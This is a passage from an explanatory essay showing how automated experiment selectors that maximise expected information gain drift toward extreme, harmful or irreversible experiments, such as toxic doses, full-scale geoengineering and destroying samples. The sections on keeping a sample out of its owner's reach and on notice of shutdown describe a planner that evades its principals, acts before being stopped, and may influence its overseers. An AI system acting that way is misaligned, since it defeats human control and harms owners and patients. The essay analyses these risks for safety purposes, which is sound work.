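Most experiments have more than one setting. Suppose a chemist can raise or lower temperature and pressure by up to one unit each from their normal values, and wants to know how strongly each affects a reaction. If the effects are proportional to the changes and add together, the EIG is again ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²), where V is the variance in the outcome due to uncertainty about the effects.

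The highest score is always at a corner of the allowed region, where every setting is at one of its limits. When one setting varies and the others stay fixed, the graph of V is an upward-opening parabola or a straight line, so its highest point is at one end of the range. Moving the setting to that end never lowers the score. Doing this with each setting in turn leads from any starting point to a corner that scores at least as high.

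For example, suppose the effects each have a prior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Temperature | Pressure | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0 |
| Upper limit | Normal | 0.5 |
| Upper limit | Lower limit | 0.5 |
| Upper limit | Upper limit | 1.0 |

The selector starts with both settings at their upper limits, though both at their lower limits would score the same. After that, repeating the experiment would give 0.40 bits, while combining the upper limit of one setting with the lower limit of the other would give 0.5 bits. The selector therefore moves to another corner, and a campaign of this kind continues from corner to corner without ever trying normal conditions.

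This matters for safety because people often set limits one dial at a time. A vessel may withstand the highest temperature at normal pressure, and the highest pressure at normal temperature, but burst when both are at their highest. With 20 dials, there are over a million combinations of highest and lowest settings, and nobody is likely to have checked them all.

### How hard to push in causal discovery

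Researchers have studied the choice of strength most directly in causal discovery, which means working out which variables in a system affect which others. The software sets one variable, such as the activity of a gene, to a chosen value and observes the rest. If another variable changes in proportion to that value, the experiment has the same form as the charged-particle one, with the chosen value in place of the field.

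Earlier methods usually chose only which variable to fix and then set it to an arbitrary value, such as 0. Tigas, Annadani and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions, Where and How?*, used EIG to choose the value as well. They point out that in medicine the value could be the dose of a drug. Their software searches for the most informative value between −k and k, where the user chooses k.

Tigas and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks of 50 variables, repeating each test with 100 random starting points. Searching for the most informative value recovered the causal structure better than always using 0, which in turn did better than drawing values from the range already seen in the data. They suggest that the predictor had already learned the most about common values, so testing those values added less information.

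This is evidence that choosing experiments by an information score moves them away from ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that it moves them all the way to the limit. In nonlinear networks, the EIG can have several peaks as the value changes, and the results don't include how often the chosen value was −k or k.

Later systems also restrict the values. Zhang, Dong and Huan (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, keep them between −10 and 10. One of their examples has six variables with linear effects on each other. The prior standard deviation is 1 for the strength of the link from the first variable to the second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. By the formula above, fixing the first variable at 1 gives 2.35 bits about this link, and fixing it at 10 gives 5.64 bits. A one-step selector that scored experiments only by information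 about this link would therefore choose −10 or 10.

The best variables to fix depend on what the software is trying to learn. When it tried to learn the whole six-variable model, the best were the first and second. When it only had to learn how setting the third variable to 10 would affect the fifth and sixth, the best were the third and second.

In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Annadani, Tigas and colleagues, 2024), a trained network chooses which variable to intervene on and what value, between −1 and 1, to set it to. Its reward is the number of links identified correctly, which is a proxy for information gain. With ten variables and ten interventions, it got about 76 of the 100 entries in the table of possible links right, compared with about 72 for random interventions. In one campaign illustrated in the paper, the network began by trying different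 variables while varying the values little, and later did the reverse, which a policy that always chose the most extreme value would not do.

In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) found a different kind of extreme. They trained a small language model to propose interventions on a five-variable system whose causal links were already known, leaving only the exact form of each link to learn. The trained model aimed 99.8% of its interventions at two variables, the joint causes of a third. It reached a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for one-step EIG selection. Information gain made up 80–90% of the reward that ranked its proposals, and part of the rest was a bonus for variety. Without that bonus, the model repeatedly fixed the same variable, and the error rose to 2.82. A reward based mostly on information gain can evidently lead a trained policy to neglect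 most of a system, even when the values it chooses are moderate.

All four systems limit the size of an intervention. Any search needs boundaries, so this doesn't prove that the designers feared extreme values. In a proportional model, the limit also keeps the search for the best value from going on forever.

### Sensors at the edge of the map

The extreme can also be a place, as when engineers use a few sensors to map the temperature across a region. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the temperatures at all locations as jointly normal, with nearby temperatures closely correlated. Chen, Ji and Saibaba (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection*, give the EIG of a set of sensors as ½ log det(I + K/η²), where K is the table of covariances between the temperatures at the sensor locations and η² is the variance of the measurement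 error. For one sensor, this is the charged-particle formula with the temperature's variance at that location in place of τ²x².

A selector that adds one sensor at a time therefore always chooses the location where the temperature is most uncertain, which tends to be far from every existing sensor. *Efficient Sensor Placement from Regression with Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Jakkala and Akella, 2023) reports that early methods of this kind tended to put sensors along the borders of the area of interest and covered it poorly. According to the paper, Krause and colleagues (2008) introduced a score that measures how much the sensors reveal about locations without sensors. This score avoided the borders and reconstructed the temperatures better than earlier methods.

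A corridor of seven rooms shows the difference. Let the temperature in each room have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring rooms, 0.64 between rooms two apart, and so on. The middle room already has a nearly exact thermometer, and the engineers have one more to place.

| Distance from the middle room | Remaining variance | Information about the other rooms (bits) |
|---|---|---|
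| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 3 (end of the corridor) | 0.74 | 0.52 |

If the target is the temperature in every room, including the one that gets the thermometer, EIG is highest at the end of the corridor because it counts the information the thermometer gives about its own room. If the target is only the temperature in the other rooms, EIG is highest in the room next to the end one, which has neighbours on both sides.

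Sensors at the edge can still give a good map. Chen and colleagues used the first kind of score, and their placements reconstructed fluid flows and sea surface temperatures more accurately than an established alternative that does not use EIG. An extreme experiment also need not be dangerous, since a thermometer at the edge is harmless.

### Doses that poison four patients in five

The same mathematics is more troubling when the experiment involves giving patients a drug. Suppose the chance of a toxic reaction rises with the dose along an S-shaped logistic curve, and researchers want to learn where the curve is centred and how steep it is. They plan to give a low dose to half the patients and a high dose to the other half.

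Let p be the chance of toxicity at the high dose and 1 − p the chance at the low dose. Each patient's reaction is more informative when p is close to one half, as measured by p(1 − p), but the steepness is easier to estimate when the doses are far apart, as measured by z, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In a large trial with n patients, the EIG is a constant plus the base-2 logarithm of n × p(1 − p) × z. The best pair of doses therefore maximizes p(1 − p) × z.

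| Toxicity at the two doses | p(1 − p) | z | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 18% and 82% | 0.145 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.09 | 2.20 | 0.20 |

The maximum is at response rates of about 18% and 82%, a standard result in the statistics of dose-response curves. This is a sensible design if "response" means that an insecticide kills an insect or a painkiller works. If it means toxicity, about four in five patients in the high-dose group, and half of all patients in the trial, are poisoned. Cancer trials to find the highest tolerable dose usually aim for severe toxicity in roughly 20–33% of patients. The formula scores the design the same in all these cases, for the same reason that recovery and death had the same score.

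The best doses are extreme in their effect, but they aren't the largest available, because a dose that poisons nearly everyone reveals little about the curve. They also depend on what the researchers want to learn. If the researchers already know the steepness and want only the centre of the curve, the best design gives every patient the dose that poisons half of them. The best two doses for learning only the steepness are further apart, poisoning about 8% and 92% of patients.

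If the researchers avoid the high dose by ruling out any dose with a toxicity rate above one third, the best remaining pair of doses has rates of about 33% and 5%. They would then need about 1.9 times as many patients to learn as much, but fewer people would have toxic side effects, about 37 out of 194 compared with 50 out of 100. For a trial of any fixed size, the first design would still have the higher EIG, which is why statisticians have developed designs with a penalty for toxicity.

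### When a small test teaches almost nothing

Sometimes a gentle experiment is nearly useless. In the charged-particle formula, the EIG is roughly proportional to x² when the field is weak, so a reading at a tenth of the strength provides about a hundredth of the information.

The best-known case is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2010, the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued that testing the climate's response would require close to full deployment for a decade, because natural changes in weather and climate would hide the effect of a small test. They warned that a test on that scale could disrupt food production.

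If each year provides one independent reading of the climate, ten years of a test at full strength would give as much information as a thousand years at a tenth of the strength. In 2011, Douglas MacMynowski and colleagues examined this trade-off between a test's strength and its length. A weaker test can compensate by running longer, but with natural variation this large, it may have to run for a very long time.

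Averaging over a longer period can't solve every problem either. Robock and colleagues pointed out that new particles may grow larger when they enter a cloud of existing ones, which changes how much they cool the planet. Theories that disagree about this growth predict the same result for a small spray into clean air, so no number of small tests could separate them, even if the weather barely varied.

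The argument applies to the climate's response, but not to every question about geoengineering. For example, a small release can show whether a nozzle produces droplets of the right size. Volcanic eruptions also provide some strong signals without anyone choosing to run an experiment. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius, although one brief eruption can't show the effects of decades of spraying. Cooper and Velasquez give a similar example from economics, where periods of sharply rising interest rates reveal effects that are absent in calmer times.

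If the target is the climate's full response and the candidates include full deployment, an EIG selector will rank full deployment above any small test of the same length. The most informative experiment is then the action whose safety was in question, and people may be unable to undo it.

### Where extreme experiments teach nothing

The charged-particle score can rise without limit only because the model allows a deflection of any size. The outcome form of EIG shows that an experiment can't provide more information than the entropy of its outcome. A yes-or-no result therefore provides at most one bit, however strong the intervention, and a detector with 1,000 distinct readings provides at most about 10.

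Even a very strong intervention can also be uninformative, if every theory predicts the same result. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016), a study of how people learn about causes, gives a simple example. Fixing a variable y at 1 can help show whether another variable, x, affects a third, z, but not whether x affects y, because y will equal 1 either way. Fixing y at a million would not help. Similarly, in the melting-point example, only temperatures between 300°C and 400°C were informative, so a selector would have had no reason to heat the furnace to 2,000°C.

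Many biological responses level off. Suppose that the chance of a response to dose x is logistic(x − θ), where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

| Dose x | Chance of response if θ = 0 | Chance of response if θ = 2 | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.013 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 0.013 |
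| 10 | 99.995% | 99.97% | 0.0001 |

A dose can be negative here because x is on a logarithmic scale. The most informative dose is 1, halfway between the two possible values of θ. At a dose of 10, both theories predict a response in almost every case, so observing one provides almost no evidence about which theory is true. A selector with the right model will therefore avoid large doses even without a safety rule.

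The most informative dose can still be dangerous. If the response being measured is a toxic reaction, that dose would cause it in half of all cases, averaged over the two theories. The selector avoids the largest dose because the result would be too predictable, and it would avoid a harmless dose for the same reason.

### Disagreement has to grow faster than noise

The examples have a common pattern. Let D(x) be the spread of the theories' predictions for an experiment of strength x, measured as a standard deviation, and let σ(x) be the standard deviation of the noise at that strength. If the predictions and the noise both follow bell curves, the EIG is

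EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + D(x)²/σ(x)²)

For other distributions this is only a rough guide, but the principle is similar. The most extreme experiment is the most informative if the disagreement between theories grows faster than the noise all the way to the limit. If the noise starts to grow faster than the disagreement, or if the theories come back into agreement, a more moderate experiment is more informative.

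Noise that grows with the intervention can be enough to change the answer. In the charged-particle experiment, D(x) = x when τ is 1. Different assumptions about the noise give different results for the same three fields:

| Variance of the noise | EIG at x = 1 | EIG at x = 3 | EIG at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 0.50 | 1.66 | 3.33 |
| x² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 + x⁴/100 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 0.50 |

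With constant noise, the strongest field is best. In the second row, the error is always as large as the disagreement, so all fields are equally good. In the third, the error is small in weak fields but grows with the square of the field, and the best field is about 3.2.

Before a campaign starts, a reviewer could check this condition by plotting the theories' predictions and the expected noise across the whole permitted range. If the gap between the predictions is still widening relative to the noise at the edge of the range, the selector will choose experiments there, and the campaign's safety will depend on where someone set the limit.

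### Extreme experiments and wrong models

An estimate of EIG is only as accurate as the predictor's probabilities, which are least reliable far from the existing data. Near the data, past results have ruled out models that fit badly, but further away the spread of the predictions depends mostly on the predictor's built-in assumptions. A wrong assumption can therefore make the remaining models appear to disagree far more than they should.

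Suppose the particle's true charge is 1, and the apparatus has a wall that stops any deflection larger than 3. The predictor's model doesn't include the wall. Its prior for the charge is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the selector chooses a field of 10, the strongest available. The deflection would be about 10 without the wall, but the reading is about 3.

The predictor's estimate of the charge is then about 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true value is seven standard deviations away. The reading doesn't look suspicious, because anything between about −20 and 20 was plausible under the predictor's model. The loop records a gain of 3.33 bits, exactly as the selector forecast, because in this model the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the reading. An auditor who compared the forecast gain with the recorded one would therefore not detect the error.

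A field of 1 would have avoided the wall, and about fifteen readings at that strength would probably expose the mistake. But the mistake also makes the extreme experiment look more informative than the ones that would correct it. The predictor is now so confident that it scores a reading at a field of 1 at only 0.007 bits, compared with 0.50 bits for another reading at 10, so the selector chooses 10 again.

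Some evidence suggests that milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *Environmental Sensor Placement with Convolutional Gaussian Neural Processes* (Andersson, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) compared models for placing temperature sensors in Antarctica. Some standard Gaussian processes assume that the correlation between two places depends only on the distance and direction between them. A neural network trained on simulated weather learned that correlations drop sharply at the coast and across the Transantarctic Mountains. In simulated placements, it predicted the benefit of new sensors better than the standard models did, which led to more informative placements. The comparison doesn't separate errors at the extremes from other model errors.

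Systems that choose causal experiments have coped fairly well when their assumptions were moderately wrong. Annadani and colleagues trained a network that still beat random choice on ten-variable systems after the researchers changed the pattern of links, the strengths of the effects and the type of noise. Zhang and colleagues report that their system's performance declines gradually when its prior is somewhat wrong, but they list a large mismatch as a limitation. These tests are only mildly reassuring about extreme experiments, because both systems kept their interventions within fixed limits.

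Accounting for the predictor's possible errors can bring the selector back toward moderate experiments. Suppose the deflection may not be exactly proportional to the field, so the predictor includes a term κx², where κ is unknown and has a standard deviation of 0.1. This term adds little uncertainty to the prediction at a field of 1, but at a field of 10 it adds as much as the charge does.

Uncertainty about κ can make the selector more cautious or more extreme, depending on whether κ is part of the target. If the target is only the charge, the extra term acts as noise with a variance of x⁴/100, as in the third row of the noise table, and the best field falls from the strongest available to about 3.2. If the target also includes κ, information about κ counts toward the score, which rises from 3.33 to 3.83 bits at a field of 10.

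## Irreversible and hazardous experiments

A full-scale geoengineering test would be extreme, and it could also be irreversible and harmful. These properties often occur together but are different. An experiment is extreme if it lies at the edge of the range the selector may choose from, irreversible if no later action can restore the options it removed, and harmful if it damages something people care about, whether or not the damage lasts.

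| Experiment | Extreme | Irreversible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a thermometer at the end of a corridor | Yes | No | No |
| Dissolving a small piece of meteorite to analyse it | No | Yes | No |
| Giving a volunteer a moderate dose that causes a day of nausea | No | No | Yes |
| Testing the climate's full response to reflective particles | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

Strength can raise EIG directly, while harm does not appear in the formula at all.

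Irreversibility can affect experiment selection only by ruling out later experiments. One-step selection ignores later experiments, so it gives irreversibility no weight. Planned selection considers them, but only for the information they would provide about the target. If the target θ is the melting point of a metal and the furnace permanently pollutes a nearby lake, the pollution does not lower the plan's expected information gain, because studying the lake would provide no information about θ.

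### A test that uses up the sample

Suppose a laboratory has one piece of a rare meteorite. It can scan the piece in several ways, each giving 0.5 bits and leaving the piece intact. It can also dissolve the piece in acid and measure the isotopes, which gives 0.8 bits but ends the campaign because nothing is left to test. Each test answers a separate question, so one result doesn't change the score of another test. The target θ is the full list of answers.

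One-step selection compares 0.8 with 0.5 and dissolves the piece in the first round. Planned selection over two rounds compares whole campaigns:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolve | Nothing left to test | 0.8 bits |
| Scan | A different scan | 1.0 bits |
| Scan | Dissolve | 1.3 bits |

The planner runs scans before it dissolves the piece. A longer campaign postpones the destruction, but only while there are scans left to run. Suppose there are six kinds of scan, worth 3 bits altogether. With four rounds, the planner runs three scans and then dissolves the piece, gaining 2.3 bits. With seven rounds, it runs all six scans and then dissolves the piece, gaining 3.8 bits. With fifty rounds, it does the same, because no other test answers the question about isotopes.

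A selector that looks only two rounds ahead, but makes a new plan every round, also runs all six scans before it destroys anything. Each time, it plans to scan and then dissolve, but it carries out only the scan before planning again.

The planner preserves the meteorite only for the information it can provide about θ. If the laboratory bought a scanner that could measure the isotopes without acid, dissolving the piece after the scan would score zero, so the planner would have no reason to do it. Curators of rare samples take a broader view. NASA kept some of the Apollo Moon samples sealed for nearly fifty years so that scientists with better instruments could study them. A planner would do this only if its model included the future instruments and their readings would help to answer the questions in θ. Destroying evidence about questions that nobody has thought of yet does not lower its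 score.

### Keeping the sample out of reach

Planning further ahead also gives a selector more reason to steer events. Suppose the meteorite belongs to a collector, and after each round there is a 10% chance that she takes it back. A planner that runs the six scans and then dissolves the piece can now expect only 2.8 bits. If it could first spend a round having the piece moved out of her reach, it would gain nothing in that round but could then collect all 3.8 bits. Given enough rounds, it would move the piece, much as Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent protects its own code so that it can keep learning. A one-step selector would never move the piece, because doing so has zero expected information gain.

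The risk of losing access also affects when the planner destroys the sample. If the chance that the collector takes the sample back exceeds 62.5% per round, scanning first is no longer worthwhile, and the planner dissolves the sample immediately. It does the same if the laboratory announces that the next round will be the last. A person who tries to end a campaign safely by giving notice may therefore trigger the destructive test that the planner was saving for the end.

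A planner also has no general reason to avoid irreversible actions. If permanently draining a wetland made room for an observatory, the planner would compare how much information it could get from each. If θ concerned distant stars, it would assign the wetland no value.

Whether a longer horizon makes a loop safer depends on what the loop can do. If it can only scan and dissolve samples, planning preserves the samples for longer and creates few new risks. If it can also move property, order equipment or influence the people who run the campaign, planning gives it an incentive to do those things too. Either way, a longer horizon doesn't protect anything that isn't a source of information about the target.

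### The value of waiting

Economists studied a related problem when they asked whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by waiting. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn during the delay.

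*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument with two periods. Suppose a company can clear a forest for farming this year, for an immediate profit of 1, or wait and decide next year. Clearing is irreversible. From next year on, the cleared land will be worth 6 if the soil holds and −4 if it washes into the river, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

If nobody learns anything in the meantime, the land's expected value from next year is 1. Clearing it now is worth 1 + 1 = 2, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 1, so the company should clear it now.

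Now suppose a soil survey will give the answer by next year. The company can wait for the result, then clear the forest only if the soil will hold. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, which makes it better than clearing immediately. The survey raises the value of waiting from 1 to 3, and the increase of 2 is the quasi-option value.

This doesn't rule out irreversible actions. If this year's profit were 3 instead of 1, clearing the forest now would be worth 4, and the company should do it without waiting for the survey. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's original paper, which makes the same point.

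Few studies have measured the size of quasi-option value. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of forests in Costa Rica justified conserving more of them. But this effect mattered much less than how the analysts valued the forests, including their benefits to the rest of the world. An information-seeking planner has only the weaker reason to conserve a forest, which is uncertainty about its value.

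### When only acting brings the answer

The case for waiting assumes the information will arrive anyway, or that someone can get it without developing the land. In 1984, Miller and Lad, in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and the economist A. M. Freeman independently considered the situation where only development provides the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and agree that it strengthens the case for some development.

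The forest example shows this if the bad outcome is −10 instead of −4. The land's expected value from next year is then −2. Clearing the whole forest this year is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so without a chance to learn, the company should leave it alone. But if clearing a share c of the forest would show whether the soil holds, the company would earn c this year, expect to lose 2c on that land later, and be able to make an informed choice about the rest, worth 3(1 − c). The total is 3 − 4c.

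| Share that must be cleared to learn the answer | Value of clearing that share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 100% | −1.0 |

Leaving the forest alone is worth 0. If the company can learn enough by clearing a small plot, it has a reason to cut down trees it would otherwise have left standing, but if it has to clear more than three quarters of the forest, learning isn't worth it.

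Fisher and Hanemann treat the choice between waiting and acting as an empirical matter that depends on whether development is the only source of information and how much development is needed. Finding out whether there is oil off the California coast probably requires exploratory wells, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann think environmental questions are more often like the second case.

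The example also shows how option value differs from EIG. If θ is whether the soil will hold, the company starts with one bit of uncertainty. Clearing all of the forest, clearing 10% of it, and doing a survey that settles the question all have an EIG of one bit. The economist values information for the decisions it can improve, so learning the answer after clearing the whole forest is worth nothing. Lindley designed EIG for gaining knowledge and not for reaching decisions, so it is the same whether or not there is a decision left to make. A geoengineering test that required full deployment would be close to the bottom row of the table, but it would still get a high information score.

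The distinction between the two kinds of learning also appears in the debate over how quickly to adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about a technology's risks over time. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that the earlier paper's model assumes people learn at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. If harms become apparent only in use, faster adoption reveals them sooner.

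In a simple version of Gans's model, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period but, with probability μ, also causes damage of 2 per period. If people never learn about the damage, they should adopt the technology only if μ is below 50%. If a full period of use would reveal any damage, and they could then withdraw the technology, adoption is worth (1 − 2μ) in the first period and (1 − μ) in the second. The total is positive when μ is below about 67%, so it can be worth trying a technology that is probably harmful.

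That conclusion depends heavily on adoption being reversible. When it is irreversible, Gans finds that optimists should be more cautious than they would be without learning, while slightly pessimistic people may still have reason to adopt a little in order to learn. An EIG selector does not adjust its choices for irreversibility.

### A disputed hazard is worth a full bit

Experts often disagree about whether an experiment is dangerous. For an information score, the disagreement is itself a reason to run the experiment.

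Suppose a new drug is harmless according to one theory and lethal according to another, and the two theories are equally likely. Giving the drug to a volunteer would show which theory is right. The volunteer's survival is uncertain by one bit before the experiment and would be certain if the right theory were known, so the EIG is one bit. If the drug were lethal according to both theories, or harmless according to both, the EIG would be zero.

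The score is also symmetrical when one theory is more likely than the other:

| Probability that the drug is lethal | EIG of giving it to a volunteer (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

The experiment scores highest when its safety is most in doubt. Strong evidence that the drug is lethal lowers the score only as much as equally strong evidence that it is harmless does.

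A safer test may not help much. Suppose the laboratory can first test the drug on a cell culture, and this test is right 95% of the time. The test has an EIG of 0.71 bits, so a one-step selector with both options gives the drug to the volunteer. If someone runs the cell test first anyway and it indicates that the drug is lethal, there is still a 5% chance that the drug is harmless. Giving it to a volunteer would then have an EIG of 0.29 bits, the same as if the test had indicated that the drug was harmless, and the selector would do so if no other experiment scored higher.

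This argument holds only if the harm is visible in the measurements and the target includes the question that the theories disagree about. Even then, a harmless experiment may score higher, especially if it has many possible results and can therefore provide more than one bit. Finding out whether the volunteer dies is the most direct way to settle this dispute, and the score rewards settling it as it would any other dispute, without favouring harm itself.

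*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) uses a very similar pair of theories to study agents that do care about harm. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or abstains. Abstaining has a reward of zero and reveals nothing about what would have happened if the agent had acted. Acting has a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit to how bad the result can be. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in familiar situations and that similar situations have similar rewards.

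In one proof, Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that meets only very unfamiliar situations and has two theories about the reward for acting. Either acting always earns 1, or the reward falls steadily as situations become less familiar. Suppose the theories are equally likely, there are 100 rounds, and acting in any round would lose 999 if the second theory is true. On average, an agent that never acts misses out on 50 points, while an agent that acts once to find out which theory is true loses about 500. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall per round will shrink toward zero in a setting like this, and conclude that the agent should always abstain.

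An EIG selector with the same two theories would act in the first round. Acting would provide almost one bit of information, since the measurement noise is small compared with a difference of 1,000 points, while abstaining would provide none. Both agents could have the same predictor and the same estimate of the danger.

### Agents that have to try everything

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a more general version of this dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Any guarantee of good performance therefore needs an extra assumption, usually that the agent can recover from every mistake, already knows enough to avoid disaster, or can get help.

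Another approach is to weaken the standard of optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward converges to the best it could achieve from its current situation. Once it has entered Hell, where every action is equally bad, anything it does is optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* acknowledges that an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and earns nothing afterwards, meets this standard.

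Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this lenient guarantee has a severe cost. Their theorem makes two main assumptions:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This is an enormous class, which includes worlds whose laws change without warning.
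2. The agent's actual environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

It follows that, with probability 1, the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated if, after some point, it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself with more than a negligible probability. They reason that an advanced agent acting freely in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself, so losing every such opportunity would mean losing much of its ability to act.

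The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has opened a valve nine times, with poor results, and can always open it again. Its observations so far cannot distinguish the real world from one that is identical until the tenth opening, after which every reward is maximal. That second world's probabilities are computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it. But if the agent never opened the valve again, it would miss the maximal reward forever in that world, and the guarantee would be false. The agent must therefore open the valve a tenth time.

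The same argument applies to the eleventh time, every later time, and any sequence of actions the agent could carry out. If opening the valve has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The assumption about heaven is needed because an agent already receiving maximal rewards would have no reason to open the valve.

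BayesExp and Inq, two of the agents the theorem covers, use expected information gain to decide when to explore. Cohen and colleagues tested both on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. A trapped agent lost 30 points per step forever, while a reward dispenser gave 1 point three quarters of the time. The agents explored until they fell into traps, and over 20 runs they scored lower on average than an agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were. Because traps were common and the agents had no warning of their locations, we can't infer from this test how often a well-informed laboratory system would make such a mistake.

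A strong objection to applying the theorem to real systems is that nobody needs them to be asymptotically optimal. A laboratory can rule out worlds where the tenth turn of a valve brings paradise, and a system that ignores such worlds doesn't have to keep turning the valve. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", because it requires an agent to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside. Cohen and colleagues largely agree. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and later recognized that by leaving the question unsettled he had given up asymptotic optimality.

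The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the experiment loop, since an EIG selector has no guarantee about reward. Its behaviour depends on how probable the predictor considers each theory. If the predictor gives the boy a one-in-a-billion chance of flying, the jump has an EIG of about 0.00000003 bits, and almost any other experiment will score higher. The selector would choose the jump only after it had run out of higher-scoring experiments, and only if it had no stopping rule. A minimum score would rule out the jump, but not an experiment like the drug test, where informed people disagree about the danger and the score is a full bit.

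AIXI, the idealized reward-seeking agent, can stop exploring even without a minimum score. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The first always gives half a point. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and one point from then on, with a 50% prior probability that it will never give anything. A simplified version of AIXI has good reason to try the second button at the start, because this raises its expected reward from 0.50 to at least 0.59 points per step, with later rewards discounted. But if it has tried the second button at step 100 and received nothing, the probability that the button will ever give a point is only 1 in 103. Trying it again would be worth at most 0.46 points per step, so the agent presses the first button from then on. It may be missing a better reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

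An EIG selector would keep pressing the second button. After the failure at step 100, pressing it again has an EIG of about 0.0014 bits, while pressing the first has an EIG of exactly zero, because every theory predicts the same half point. AIXI stops because each further test would mean giving up that half point, and the EIG formula does not include that loss.

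## Putting a price on harm inside the score

A designer can add the missing losses to the formula. The simplest way is to estimate the harm an experiment would do, convert it into bits and subtract it:

score(x) = EIG(x) − λ × expected harm(x)

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty in bits for each unit of harm. The two earlier treatments had equal EIG, although one killed 30% of patients and the other 70%. Any positive λ breaks that tie. If a death counts as one unit of harm, the safer treatment scores 0.4λ bits higher.

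The other common approach divides the information by the harm, or by some other cost such as money or time. The two can rank the same experiments differently:

| Experiment | EIG (bits) | Expected harm | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 100 | EIG per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 200 |
| Moderate | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −1.0 | 50 |
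| Strong | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 0 | −18 | 10 |

With subtraction, the choice moves from the strong experiment to the moderate one and then the gentle one as the price λ rises. At a price of 1,000, all three score below zero and the selector does nothing. Division always ranks the gentle experiment first, and it never ranks doing nothing first, because any experiment with some information and some harm has a positive ratio. It would also rank an experiment with 0.001 bits and a one-in-a-million harm above everything in the table. Designers usually prevent this by adding a constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.01, the ratios are about 9.5, 33 and 9.5, and the moderate experiment wins. The constant therefore influences the choice much as λ does under subtraction, and someone has to choose its value too.

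The manual for *cvxoptdes* (2026), a software package for designing experiments, describes a similar pair of options. Users can subtract a cost from the criterion or multiply the information by a weight. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the best design unchanged, but doubling all the subtracted costs has the same effect as doubling λ. The manual also notes that subtracting a cost is the dual of limiting the total cost, with λ as the multiplier that enforces the limit.

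Dividing information by harm suits a campaign with a fixed allowance of harm. If an ethics board allows 5 units of harm in total, a design that causes 0.1 units per patient can include 50 patients, and one that causes 0.5 can include 10. Statisticians measure what each patient contributes by Fisher information, which adds up across patients, so the best design gives the most information per unit of harm.

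### What one bit is worth

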